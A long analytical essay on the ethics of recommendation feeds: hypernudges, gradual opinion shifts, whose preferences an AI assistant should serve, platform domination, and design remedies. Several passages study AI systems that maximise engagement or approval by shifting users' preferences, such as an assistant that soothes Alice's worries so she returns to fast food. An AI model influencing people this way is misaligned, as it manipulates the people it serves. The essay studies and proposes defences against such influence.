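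Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes in response to feedback. Personalization alone doesn't make a nudge a hypernudge, since a school can tailor ordinary reminder texts to how much of a form each student has filled in. The bigger difference is that hypernudges "follow", in Mills's phrase, so a refusal can lead to another nudge. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who takes it fast, and someone who declines to become an organ donor when she gets her driving licence isn't then asked to donate only her kidneys.

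People often welcome this kind of steering. Drivers want Google Maps to keep correcting them because they entered the destination, but nobody enters one when they scroll through a social media feed.

### The argument from permissible steps

Someone who runs a feed could defend it like this:

1. It is permissible to nudge a person who can easily refuse.
2. Each item in the feed is a nudge that the user can easily refuse, because she can scroll past it.
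3. If every step in a series is permissible, the series is permissible.
4. So the whole series is permissible, wherever it takes her.

Many critics of nudging would reject the opening claim, but the argument has problems even if they grant it.

Scrolling past a post is easy, but it doesn't end the series, because the system uses the refusal to choose what to try next. Mills quotes the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing, who argues that people can't opt out of hypernudges "without quitting the service altogether", and quitting a social network means losing touch with people on it. Repeated attempts, such as weekly letters, can also succeed where a single one would fail.

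She also has to notice that there is something to refuse. Yeung cites research on privacy in which people struggle to judge the risk of a single transaction, because the harms build up over many. Opinions could change in the same way. She might read a post slightly more hostile to immigration than she is. It could be followed by a post from the other side, or by ninety-nine more, each a little more hostile than the last. The first post is the same either way, so no one can tell from her willingness to read it whether she would agree to the series.

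The weakest step in the argument is the inference from harmless parts to a harmless whole. It is permissible to walk behind a stranger for one street but not to follow her across the city all day, even though she could go into a shop at any moment and every street is open to the public. Following her is wrong because the steps are connected, with the follower turning each corner because she did.

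This doesn't make every long series wrong. A friend might lend someone a novel every month, choosing each one by how she liked the last, and completely change her tastes over ten years without doing anything wrong. The stranger's case shows only that we have to judge the series as a whole, rather than infer from the individual steps whether it is wrong.

An operator might therefore tell users at the start where it intends to steer them. Yeung imagines Facebook telling its users that it designed their feeds to make them favour its preferred candidates. Those who object could then leave, and those who stay might count as having consented. But few people read such notices, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. An operator whose algorithm is optimised only for clicks can't give this warning, because the operator doesn't know where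 the algorithm will steer users.

### How far small steps can go

Suppose that each item a reader sees is 0.1 above her current opinion on the scale from −1 to +1, and that she moves a tenth of the way toward it. She shifts by only 0.01 per item, but a hundred items would take her from −0.5, fairly opposed, to +0.5, fairly in favour.

Suppose also that she dismisses anything more than 0.2 away from her own view. On the first day she would dismiss an article at +0.5. Yet she accepts all hundred items, because she compares each one with her current opinion, which the previous items have already shifted. Gradualness matters morally mainly because she really does agree to each step, but is never asked about the result while she would still object to it.

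In the one-reader model, the reader's prior belief acts as an anchor, pulling her back harder the further she moves from it. With α and γ both at 0.15, once she has shifted by 0.1, each new item pushes her forward by 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 and the anchor pulls her back by the same amount. She therefore stops at −0.4, however many items follow. For other weights, the shift stops at 0.1 × γ/α.

That result assumes that the anchor stays fixed. If each item also moves the anchor 1% of the way toward her current opinion, her opinion keeps drifting, eventually by about 0.0009 per item, and reaches +0.5 after roughly 970 items, or a little over three months at ten a day. After twenty items, a reader with a fixed anchor and a reader with a moving one would both have shifted by about 0.10, so you couldn't tell them apart in a short experiment.

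How far small steps can go therefore depends on whether anchors move. Some probably do over long periods. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) cites evidence that people who emigrate tend to take on some of the values of their new country. The experiments on feeds don't show that anchors moved. Some of the influence of X's algorithm seems to last, but the accounts that people began to follow could explain that. Months of reranking had small effects, which fit a fixed anchor better than a moving one.

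In the model, a controller has no reason to go slowly. A constant supply of articles at +1 would move the same reader all the way to +0.25 with her anchor fixed at −0.5. Small steps work better only if people ignore or resist large ones, and then they work partly because each is too small to prompt an objection.

### Which self should judge

Suppose a reader values a day of news at 5 and a day of clips at 2. After a single day of clips, she values a day of news at 1 and a day of clips at 8 from then on. News doesn't change her tastes.

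| Who scores the days | Ten days of news | Ten days of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her old self | 50 | 20 |
| Whichever self she is that day | 50 | 74 |
| Her new self | 10 | 80 |

The total of 74 comes from one day at 2 and nine days at 8. The move to clips is a loss by her old preferences and a great improvement by her new ones.

Scoring each day by the self who lives through it assumes that the two selves use the same units. If one point from the new self is worth half a point from the old one, the clips score 2 + 36 = 38 and news scores higher, even though neither self has changed her mind. We can't learn the right exchange rate from clicks and ratings.

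*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this kind of scoring goes against what a person wants both before and after he is influenced. At first, he values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, he values being left alone at 25 and more influence at 20. He would rather be left alone in both cases, but ten steps of constant influence score 180 and ten steps of inaction score 50, so a system that adds up the scores will influence him anyway.

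### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues start from the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts repeatedly. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), replaces the single reward function with one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in, and lets the system's actions change that state. A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because all of these affect how someone rates an outcome.

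If the person would rate the same policy best in every cognitive state they could reach, the designer can choose that policy. Otherwise the designer has to decide which states' ratings count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. The table shows how each applies to the reader of news and clips, assuming that without the system she would read news and keep her old tastes.

| Standard | Whose preferences count | Result | Main weakness |
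|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day's self | Clips | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The self at the end | Clips | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The self at the start | News | Can lock in whatever tastes she began with |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the system | News | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Each day's self, but the system may not alter how she changes | News | Often allows only inaction |
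| Myopic | Today's self, looking no further than today | News | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One self, chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | News | One objection can block a good change |

Under the real-time standard, clips score higher than news over any period longer than two days. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible selves and a permanent change. If the changed self gives even slightly higher average scores than the original could, influence becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. For example, if the new self valued clips at only 5.1, changing her would be the better policy from the 32nd day.

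They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time standard, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots resembles the final standard, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Gârbacea wants assistants to keep adapting as users' preferences evolve, and describes the key difficulty as separating stable preferences from passing noise. But the assistant can also produce stable preferences.

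Serving only a person's initial preferences can backfire as a safeguard, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The natural-shifts and myopic standards give the same result. Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure. Not everyone will agree that the first push is wrong, since Derek never made happiness a condition, but it is hard to defend keeping him there once he wants to stop.

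Two of their other examples have the same scores. Bob isn't interested in conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if the system made him a believer. Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but would be glad of its encouragement once she got moving. At first, each gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being influenced. Once influenced, each gives 100 to more influence and −100 to being left alone. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to encourage Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both.

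One could object that the model leaves out what matters. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information and put it into the scores. The missing facts include how the change came about. Conspiracy theories would change Bob by giving him false beliefs, whereas exercise would give Diana more energy. Someone who compares only their satisfaction before and after will miss this difference.

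ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All Taylor's possible selves rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career.

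Such agreement is rare, and even selves who would exist only if the system created them have a veto. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who hates science programmes, that possible Bob can stop the system from recommending one to the actual Bob. The standard also requires a definition of inaction, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

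They don't conclude that assistance is hopeless. People help friends through changes of heart without a theory of whose preferences count, and designers might also find acceptable compromises. But friends usually know how a change came about, and the scores don't record that.

### Being glad afterwards

People often justify a push by saying the other person will be glad of it later. This is one way to read Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that it is unclear whether people should make this judgement before or after the nudge, and what follows if the nudge itself makes them like the outcome.

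In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than reminding them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries, and she goes back to fast food without guilt and ends up truly satisfied. If her later approval were enough, the assistant would have done nothing wrong.

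Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein's test more strictly, so that it depends on what people would say afterwards if they had all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases. This doesn't solve the problem, because people's values can change without any mistake on their part. A government might nudge a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is sincerely glad he adopted, but it still seems wrong to have nudged him toward a life he didn't want by changing what he wanted.

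A person's later approval can also support nudges in either direction, as with the new employee who would be happy with either pension rate. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden on a similar case, in which a patient called Thomas will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to treat the nudge as changing Thomas's preferences at all, since the doctor may only have drawn his attention to one side. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that people's own judgement gives no single answer about life-changing experiences.

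Asking both before and after would protect the childless man, who would have said no beforehand. But Pettigrew argues that this fails too. He draws instead on his earlier theory, which gives some weight to each self's values. For the reader of news and clips, news is then the better choice only if her old self gets more than 70% of the weight. The theory makes the disagreement explicit, but people who disagree about whether the feed wronged her will probably also disagree about the weights.

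A person may also approve both before and after a change because her wants had already adjusted to what she could get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes*, a 1983 book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a feed gradually stops showing long articles, a reader may stop missing them and say, both before and after the last one disappears, that she doesn't mind.

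Adaptation isn't always a reason to discount what people want. If a runner loses the use of her legs and comes to love swimming, it would be insulting to tell her that her new preference doesn't count. Her contentment is a good reason to build a pool, but it would be a poor excuse for a driver who had caused her injury. Similarly, when a platform removes an option, the fact that users no longer ask for it is a poor excuse for having removed it.

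### Education

Education is the hardest case for any rule against changing what people want, because education often aims to change it. A student may take a literature course for the credits and leave it wanting to read poetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that change people's core preferences and teach them something they could not have known otherwise. If reading poetry is like this, the student wasn't well placed to judge the course before taking it. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

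If a standard lets people veto a change beforehand, it would forbid the course if she objected. A standard that relies on their judgment afterward would allow the course, but it would also allow a school that turns children into contented fanatics, because they too would be glad they went.

Part of the difference is that a good literature teacher also gives students the means to disagree. Someone who learns to explain why a poem works can use the same skill to argue that the teacher's favourite poem doesn't. A school for fanatics has to withhold that skill, or punish students who use it. This can't be the whole answer, since small children learn to like vegetables and to sit through piano practice long before they can assess the reasons. But they grow up and meet other teachers, and can then give up what they were taught to like or do.

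A feed could educate someone in this sense. A person who watches a few cooking videos, learns to cook and starts inventing dishes has gained a new interest and the ability to pursue it without the feed. An engagement-driven feed can accommodate almost any such interest, but it isn't rewarded for encouraging a wish to spend less time on the feed. We would need to know whether the reader who moved from news to clips discovered something in them that her old self had missed, or only got used to them, before comparing the change to an education, and her scores of 1 and 8 would be the same in either case.

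## Domination: the power to steer, even when it is used well

Even if a feed leaves its users' tastes alone, or changes them only in ways they welcome, its owner could decide to do something else tomorrow. According to republicanism, a school of political philosophy named after the Roman Republic and unrelated to the American party, the users already have a complaint because they depend on the owner's goodwill.

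### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant having no boss. They illustrated this with a slave who may do as he likes, but only because his kind master lets him. If freedom is just the absence of interference, the slave is free as long as his master stays kind. Republican philosophers say he is not free even then, because they understand freedom as *non-domination*, the absence of a power over one's choices that one doesn't control.

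Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts someone as dominated in a choice if another agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer might be able to fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but let her say what she likes at election time. She speaks with his permission, so she is dominated even if he never withdraws it.

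Pettit limits the complaint about domination to basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. People need enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They may not need protection from trivial penalties.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that a group of neighbours could always gang up on someone, so on Pettit's account everyone would be dominated all the time. Pettit replies that an agent who can interfere is different from one who might someday exist. Neighbours who have never organized can't yet act together, but a company with a working feed can change it today. Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to dominate anyone. If so, a company that doesn't know its ranking could shift political opinions can't shift them at will, and its users would become less free if it learned how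 from an experiment.

Kolodny thinks the real complaint about domination is being ranked as someone's inferior. Pettit argues that, if so, goodwill from the person with power could be enough to resolve it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well-meaning, but Pettit thinks she also needs the law to change. People who disagree about Nora will probably also disagree about whether a platform owner's promise to behave well is enough.

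Domination and manipulation can each occur without the other. The employer who lets his worker speak dominates her without influencing her. For the reverse, suppose a smoker asks a friend to use any trick he likes to keep her off cigarettes until she tells him to stop. He exaggerates the risks and plays on her guilt, often without her noticing. This is manipulation on most accounts, but she set the terms and can end it. Capasso similarly argues in *Manipulation as digital invasion* that manipulation becomes domination only when the person can't control it, so a digital nudge can't be judged by transparency alone.

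### The argument against platforms

Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, argues that social media companies dominate their users as citizens. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The owner of a large feed can change what millions of people see whenever it likes.
2. Changing what people see interferes with important choices, such as how they take part in politics.
3. The people affected can't effectively contest the changes.
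4. They can't leave without losing something important.
5. Anyone who has such a power over people, and whom they don't control, dominates them.
6. So the owner dominates its users, even if it treats them well.

**Can the owner change the feed at will?** Laws, advertisers and users limit what an owner can do. Aytac argues that laws still leave owners discretion, because companies have to interpret vague terms such as "hate speech" and technology changes faster than legislation. Commercial pressure also leaves owners some discretion. The rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed how long people spent on each platform, so an owner could probably adopt or drop one at little cost.

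Newspaper owners, like platforms, choose what their readers see. But Aytac argues that owners mainly control what journalists say, while platforms control what citizens say to one another. Another difference is that every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival can point out its bias, whereas nobody else sees a particular user's feed.

**Does a weak influence count as interference?** Suspending an account clearly counts. Aytac gives the example of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston nonprofit whose account Twitter suspended after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Ranking is less clear, because a post at the bottom of a feed is still there. Aytac argues that ranking changes how hard an option is to pursue. If a feed rewards hostility, reasoned discussion takes more time and patience. A feed that made it hard to do anything but deliberate politely would also interfere,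 since people sometimes have good reason to be uncompromising. Pettit's definition allows for this, since making an option harder can turn it into a different option, but a few extra seconds of scrolling looks like one of his trivial penalties.

There is evidence that X's feed shifts attitudes slightly. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, answers a similar doubt about whether government nudges matter by arguing that small influences can add up if they reach into more and more areas of life. Aytac adds that an effect too small to matter to one person can matter across a population. Some republican theorists call this *micro-domination*.

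Suppose a feed has ten million voters among its users and changes how one in 200 of them vote. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close election. But the other 99.5% vote as they would have anyway, so it is hard to say that the owner controls their choices. The stronger complaint is that the owner has far more influence on the result than anyone else. Aytac treats such unequal influence as a separate problem from domination, pointing out that a rich person with more free time for politics undermines equality without dominating anyone. The charge of domination is therefore more convincing for people who use a platform to speak than for people who only read, because the owner can take away the speakers' audience.

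The owner can dominate those speakers even though the platform gave them their audience. A loan also widens a borrower's options, but the lender can still use the debt to control her.

Users can report posts and appeal some decisions, and Facebook's Oversight Board can overturn the company's rulings on content. Aytac objects that these channels still depend on the goodwill of corporate boards. The channels also deal with decisions about particular posts. If a change in the weights halves the number of people who see a user's posts, she has no ruling to appeal and may not know that anything has changed.

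**Is a user dominated if she can quit?** Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that republicans should celebrate competitive markets, and in *Exit Left* recommends exit as the best protection against abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians. Pettit also counts divorce among the ways people can protect themselves. If users could leave easily, an owner would have to keep them happy.

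Schmidt doubts that customers can keep a company's nudges in check by leaving. A customer who leaves doesn't tell the company which nudge drove her away, and she may never have noticed it. The most effective nudges also bring in the most business, so the market rewards them. Leaving is an especially weak check on a feed that changes what people want, because the users it has changed most may be the least likely to leave.

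How much people lose by leaving also varies. Suppose 500 people follow a campaigner on one platform. If she moves to another alone, she loses them all, although nobody would lose anything if they all moved together. Someone who watches cooking videos on one of five similar apps can switch and lose almost nothing, so she hardly seems dominated. It is much more plausible to say that the campaigner is. Quitting also protects only the person who quits, and only in part, since she still lives under the government that other users help elect. Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* argues that platforms also have power indirectly, through the social and economic structures they shape.

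Pettit thinks uncontrolled power is objectionable even when its holder uses it well. He sees two separate grounds for concern, the probability of interference and the fact of being under someone's power, and thinks the second remains however small the first becomes. Not everyone will share that intuition about a social media feed. But even someone who cares only about the probability of abuse should look beyond the present owner's character, because owners change, as Twitter's did in 2022 without its users having a say.

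### Nudges under public control

Governments have more power than platforms, so one might expect republican theorists to oppose government nudges even more strongly. Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2012 that the mere authority to nudge gives a government more arbitrary power over its citizens. The worry is that people can't control an influence they can't detect.

Schmidt's reply starts from one of Pettit's examples. Someone who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to her candy cabinet, and can get it back with 24 hours' notice. Her partner interferes with her choices but doesn't dominate her, because she sets the terms. She doesn't have to keep intervening to stay in control, just as a rider is still in control when she leaves the reins loose because the horse is going the right way.

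For a government, Schmidt sets two conditions. The first is transparency, which means that a "watchful person" could detect each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, even if people don't notice every one. A general announcement isn't enough, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal advertising and people still couldn't tell when. Schmidt points out that many rules on cars and medicines are harder to follow than nudges that meet this condition. Some critics expect nudges to stop working once people know about them, but Schmidt cites a study of forms recording people's wishes for future medical care, in which telling people about the default didn't make it less effective.

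The second condition is democratic control, which requires elections as well as courts, a free press and organizations that can challenge a policy after it takes effect. LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018), Schmidt's summary for general readers, mentions the February 2018 vote in which the upper house of the Dutch parliament made organ donation the default, by 38 votes to 36. Opponents knew what the nudge was and could argue against it in public, and anyone who still objected could opt out.

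A critic writing for Law & Liberty doubts that such scrutiny will usually happen, because voters have little incentive to study politics. Schmidt, following Pettit, relies on specialist groups to keep watch. This is reasonable for organ donation, but few groups will follow the wording of every tax reminder. In *The ethics of nudging*, Schmidt and Engelen (2020) accept that governments don't always meet the conditions. They mention a worry that partly privatizing Britain's nudge unit left a gap in accountability.

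Simpson and Kolodny object that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they may be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people can act together only through set procedures, such as elections and legal challenges. Similarly, drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road don't gain the power to attack cyclists together.

That still leaves people who keep losing votes. Pettit's test is whether someone who loses, for example because the state builds a prison near her home, has good reason to think it was tough luck rather than officials' hostility. A nudge is easier to defend than a prison because she can refuse it as well as oppose it. But she can only do either if she knows about it, and in *The problem with nudge policies is that they threaten our freedom*, Zoido-Oses (2014) considers the threat to dissent the real problem with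 nudging.

### Private feeds and personal influence

Companies' nudges usually fail both of Schmidt's conditions. Schmidt concludes that anyone worried about domination should want more public nudging, to limit nudging by companies. A government could require stricter default privacy settings, or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

The proposal is riskier for a political feed, because officials would be influencing what people read about officials. A rule that every feed must offer certain settings gives them little control over opinion, but a rule about which political posts to promote could give them a great deal. Users might then be subject to the power of officials instead of the platform's.

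Personalization makes transparency harder. A pension default is the same for every new employee, so one watchful person can find it and complain on behalf of the rest. In a personalized feed, a user who stops seeing posts about a strike can't tell whether the cause is her own clicks, a new ranking weight or a decision about people like her. Schmidt and Engelen add that with machine learning, even the designers may be unable to explain why an algorithm showed someone a particular item.

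Personalized feeds also raise a problem of unequal treatment, because they treat people differently by design. Pettit warns against states that can deal with individuals as they please, without having to treat like cases alike, and recommends general laws as a safeguard. A feed's operator could still publish general rules about what the system optimizes, what data it uses and who may change it. Outsiders would need data from many users to check whether the operator follows those rules.

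### What control by users would require

Two feeds could run the same code and show the same posts today, but differ in how their weights can be changed. The owner of the first can change them only after publishing the proposal, hearing objections and winning the approval of a body elected by its users. The owner of the second can change them tonight without telling anyone. A user would notice no difference between the feeds, and neither manipulates her more than the other, but on the republican view she is freer on the first.

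A *published target* is the easiest part of this to copy. A platform could publish its weights and announce changes in advance, much as Singapore does with its road charges. But publication alone gives users no control. X, for example, has published its code and can still change its feed at any time.

Users also need a *right to contest* the target before someone who can reverse a change and whom the owner can't overrule. Groups should be able to bring complaints, since one person can rarely detect an effect on millions. It is less clear who should have a vote. Aytac suggests the platform's users within each political community, and would let other citizens join by signing up. That is awkward for someone who stays off a platform because she objects to it, since she would have to join to get a vote.

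A *usable exit* would let the campaigner leave without losing her 500 followers, or stay and choose a different ranking. Aytac sees some promise in a marketplace of ranking algorithms but warns that it could fragment the public further, leaving citizens with too little common knowledge to act together.

Someone who watches cooking videos may need only a way to leave the platform. Leaving helps much less when a country conducts its politics there, because people who leave, or who never joined, still live with the results. They need a say in how the feed works, and users who keep being outvoted still need a way to leave.

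## Design that preserves autonomy

Even if users could vote on what a feed optimizes for, its ranking algorithm could still change those users in ways nobody voted for. Some researchers have tried to build limits on influence into the algorithm. Others leave the algorithm unchanged and give people settings, warnings or skills.

### Predicting and penalizing shifts

In their 2022 work on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed an early remedy. Before releasing a new recommender, an operator would predict how it will change people and train it to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe.

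The prediction comes from a model trained on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model infers what a user probably wants now from her history, and training adjusts it so that those inferred wants better explain her next choice. To test a new recommender, the operator lets it make a recommendation, has the model simulate her choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats. This forecasts her preferences under a recommender that no real person has used.

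In training, each item she picks gets one score based on her preferences at the time, one based on the preferences she started with, and one based on those she would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender tries to maximize the sum. Suppose a clip scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and a documentary scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A recommender that counts only her preferences at the time would show her the clip, but one that uses the sum would show her the documentary, which totals 1.7 to the clip's 1.2.

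The table gives the average results for simulated users when the recommender learned to plan ahead.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users got nothing of value, judged by their original tastes, from the recommender that pursued only engagement. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily. The gains in the other two rows are less surprising than they look, because the penalized recommender was trained on those scores.

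A real operator couldn't look up people's true preferences and would have to rely on the forecast. In the simulation, the forecast ranked the two recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful one, predicting +2.05 instead of the −1.09 in the table. An operator who approved anything above zero would have released that recommender.

Carroll and colleagues call the preferences that develop under random recommendations "natural". They would like to know how a person's tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and fully control the process. Nobody can collect such data, so they settle for random recommendations, which at least take the choice away from the recommender.

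A random baseline still isn't neutral. A random feed moves Rossi's reader from +0.30 to +0.15, and its effect depends on what is in the pool. If creators have learned to write angry posts because an earlier algorithm rewarded them, a random sample will include many angry posts. Random sampling also isn't how people formed their tastes before feeds, when they had editors, librarians and friends. The better argument for a random baseline is that an operator can't easily skew it to serve its own interests.

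### Distance from where?

A penalty on changing a person's opinion has to measure the change from some starting point. If that starting point is the person's current opinion, the penalty can't stop slow drift.

In the earlier example, the reader with no anchor went from −0.5 to +0.5 in 100 items, each 0.1 away from her current opinion. If the penalty is the square of that distance, each item adds 0.01, for a total of 1. With items only 0.01 away, the same shift takes 1,000 items, but each adds only 0.0001, for a total of 0.1. Going ten times as slowly therefore cuts the penalty by 90%. A recommender that goes slowly enough can move her any distance with almost no penalty.

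Suppose the penalty is instead the square of her distance from −0.5, where she started. Once she reaches +0.5, the penalty is 1 per item for as long as she stays there, however slowly she got there. If moving her by *s* gets the recommender 0.2 × *s* extra clicks per item, the best shift is 0.1, because beyond that the penalty grows faster than the clicks.

The cost function in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* includes both kinds of penalty, one for mismatch with the user's current opinion and one for deviation from a fixed baseline. With the penalty weights at 1, the condition for a well-behaved design allows an engagement weight of up to about 2.9. Raising the mismatch weight to 100 increases that limit only to 3.0, while raising the deviation weight to 100 increases it to 26.6. The mismatch penalty is still useful because it discourages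 sudden pushes. *Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (2026) keeps both terms in a setting where the recommendations are divided among several operators with limited information.

A fixed baseline also penalizes changes people want. If someone at −0.5 sets out to understand the other side, the system counts each step she takes as damage. Carroll and colleagues accept that a penalty based only on initial preferences would lead the system to try to keep people as they are.

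A system could let people move their own baselines. But if a user did this after every item, her baseline would just be her current opinion, and slow drift would return. The system could instead ask her once a year, showing a sample of last year's feed beside this year's, so that she could see how big the change was before accepting or rejecting it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) replaces the penalty with a limit. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under an AI system with those she would have under a reference system, such as minimal intervention or, for a tutoring program, a human tutor. The gap may never exceed a cap, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 5 and daily measurements, a shift of 0.1 that never fades uses up the budget in 50 days, while one that fades within a week uses very little.

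Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could push someone up to the cap on the first day. Their formulas also compare averages, so a feed equally likely to move a person up or down by 0.5 would pass because its average effect is zero.

They concede that their baseline fails where a person's existing path is already harmful, as with addiction, since staying close to it would preserve the addiction. Another of their rules forbids a system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. That would distinguish Bob, whom the system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, from Diana, whom it could coax off the sofa, even though their preference scores are identical. Somebody would still have to decide which beliefs are inaccurate. The proposal is also only a mathematical sketch,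 without experiments.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Designers could also leave changes in users unpenalized but make sure the system gains nothing from causing them. Another early proposal, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), calls things like political beliefs "delicate" because it is hard to specify what they should be and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Its method trains the system only on the clicks a recommendation gets directly, not those that come from changing the user's interests.

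To do this, the designer scores each recommendation in a simulation where the user's interests either stay fixed or develop as they would have under a default such as random recommendations. In the earlier example, annoying a left-leaning reader with a right-wing article lost 0.30 clicks immediately but gained 1.14 later by raising her click rate on left-wing articles. If the simulation holds that rate fixed, only the loss remains, so training no longer rewards annoying her.

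*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. Cutting that path therefore removes the intention, but the outcome can still occur.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The modified agent goes the long way, because it calculates its score as if the person stays put. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender that had changed someone's tastes by accident would then serve the new ones.

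They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because readers in that simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster by repeating the same topics. The method would not change Rossi's recommender, which doesn't plan ahead and so has no planned gain to remove.

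The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might qualify, since they already resist many other influences. But in the experiment on X, seven weeks of exposure to the algorithm shifted some political opinions, which gives reason to doubt this. The method also needs a good simulation, because ordinary experiments can't isolate the direct gain over more than one step.

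### Controls and who uses them

All these methods protect people without asking for their input, whereas user controls rely on that input and help only if the system can respond to it. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) measures this responsiveness through an item's *reachability*, the highest probability of the item being recommended to a user that she can achieve through her own actions, such as changing old ratings or adding new ones.

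Some items are out of reach whatever the user does. Suppose a service scores films with the same two numbers as before, horror to romance and comedy to drama, and has four extreme films, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a mild romantic drama at (0.4, 0.4). The mild film is the closest to a user at (0.5, 0.5), but it scores only 0.40 for her, while the extreme romance scores 0.50. No user's numbers put the mild film first. If the service always recommends the top film, it will never recommend the mild one. If it instead picks one of the other films at random 10% of the time, every user has a 2.5% chance of being shown the mild film. A political feed that scored posts this way could put moderate posts out of reach too.

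Curmei and colleagues argue that better reachability need not make a recommender less accurate. Their measure of reachability assumes a user who knows exactly which ratings to change, so it gives an upper limit on her control. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (2026) uses a more practical test, in which software agents act as users and try to bring up chosen content within a fixed number of interactions. Outsiders could run such a test on a service whose code they can't see.

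Typing a request is an easier way to steer a feed than revising old ratings, which few people would want to do. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge how well films matched written requests, then trained a faster model to imitate its judgements. The recommender adds the faster model's score to its usual engagement score. In a simulation, the researchers tried to turn one user's recommendations into another's. Written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the distance that remained after applying the best available filters for genre and decade.

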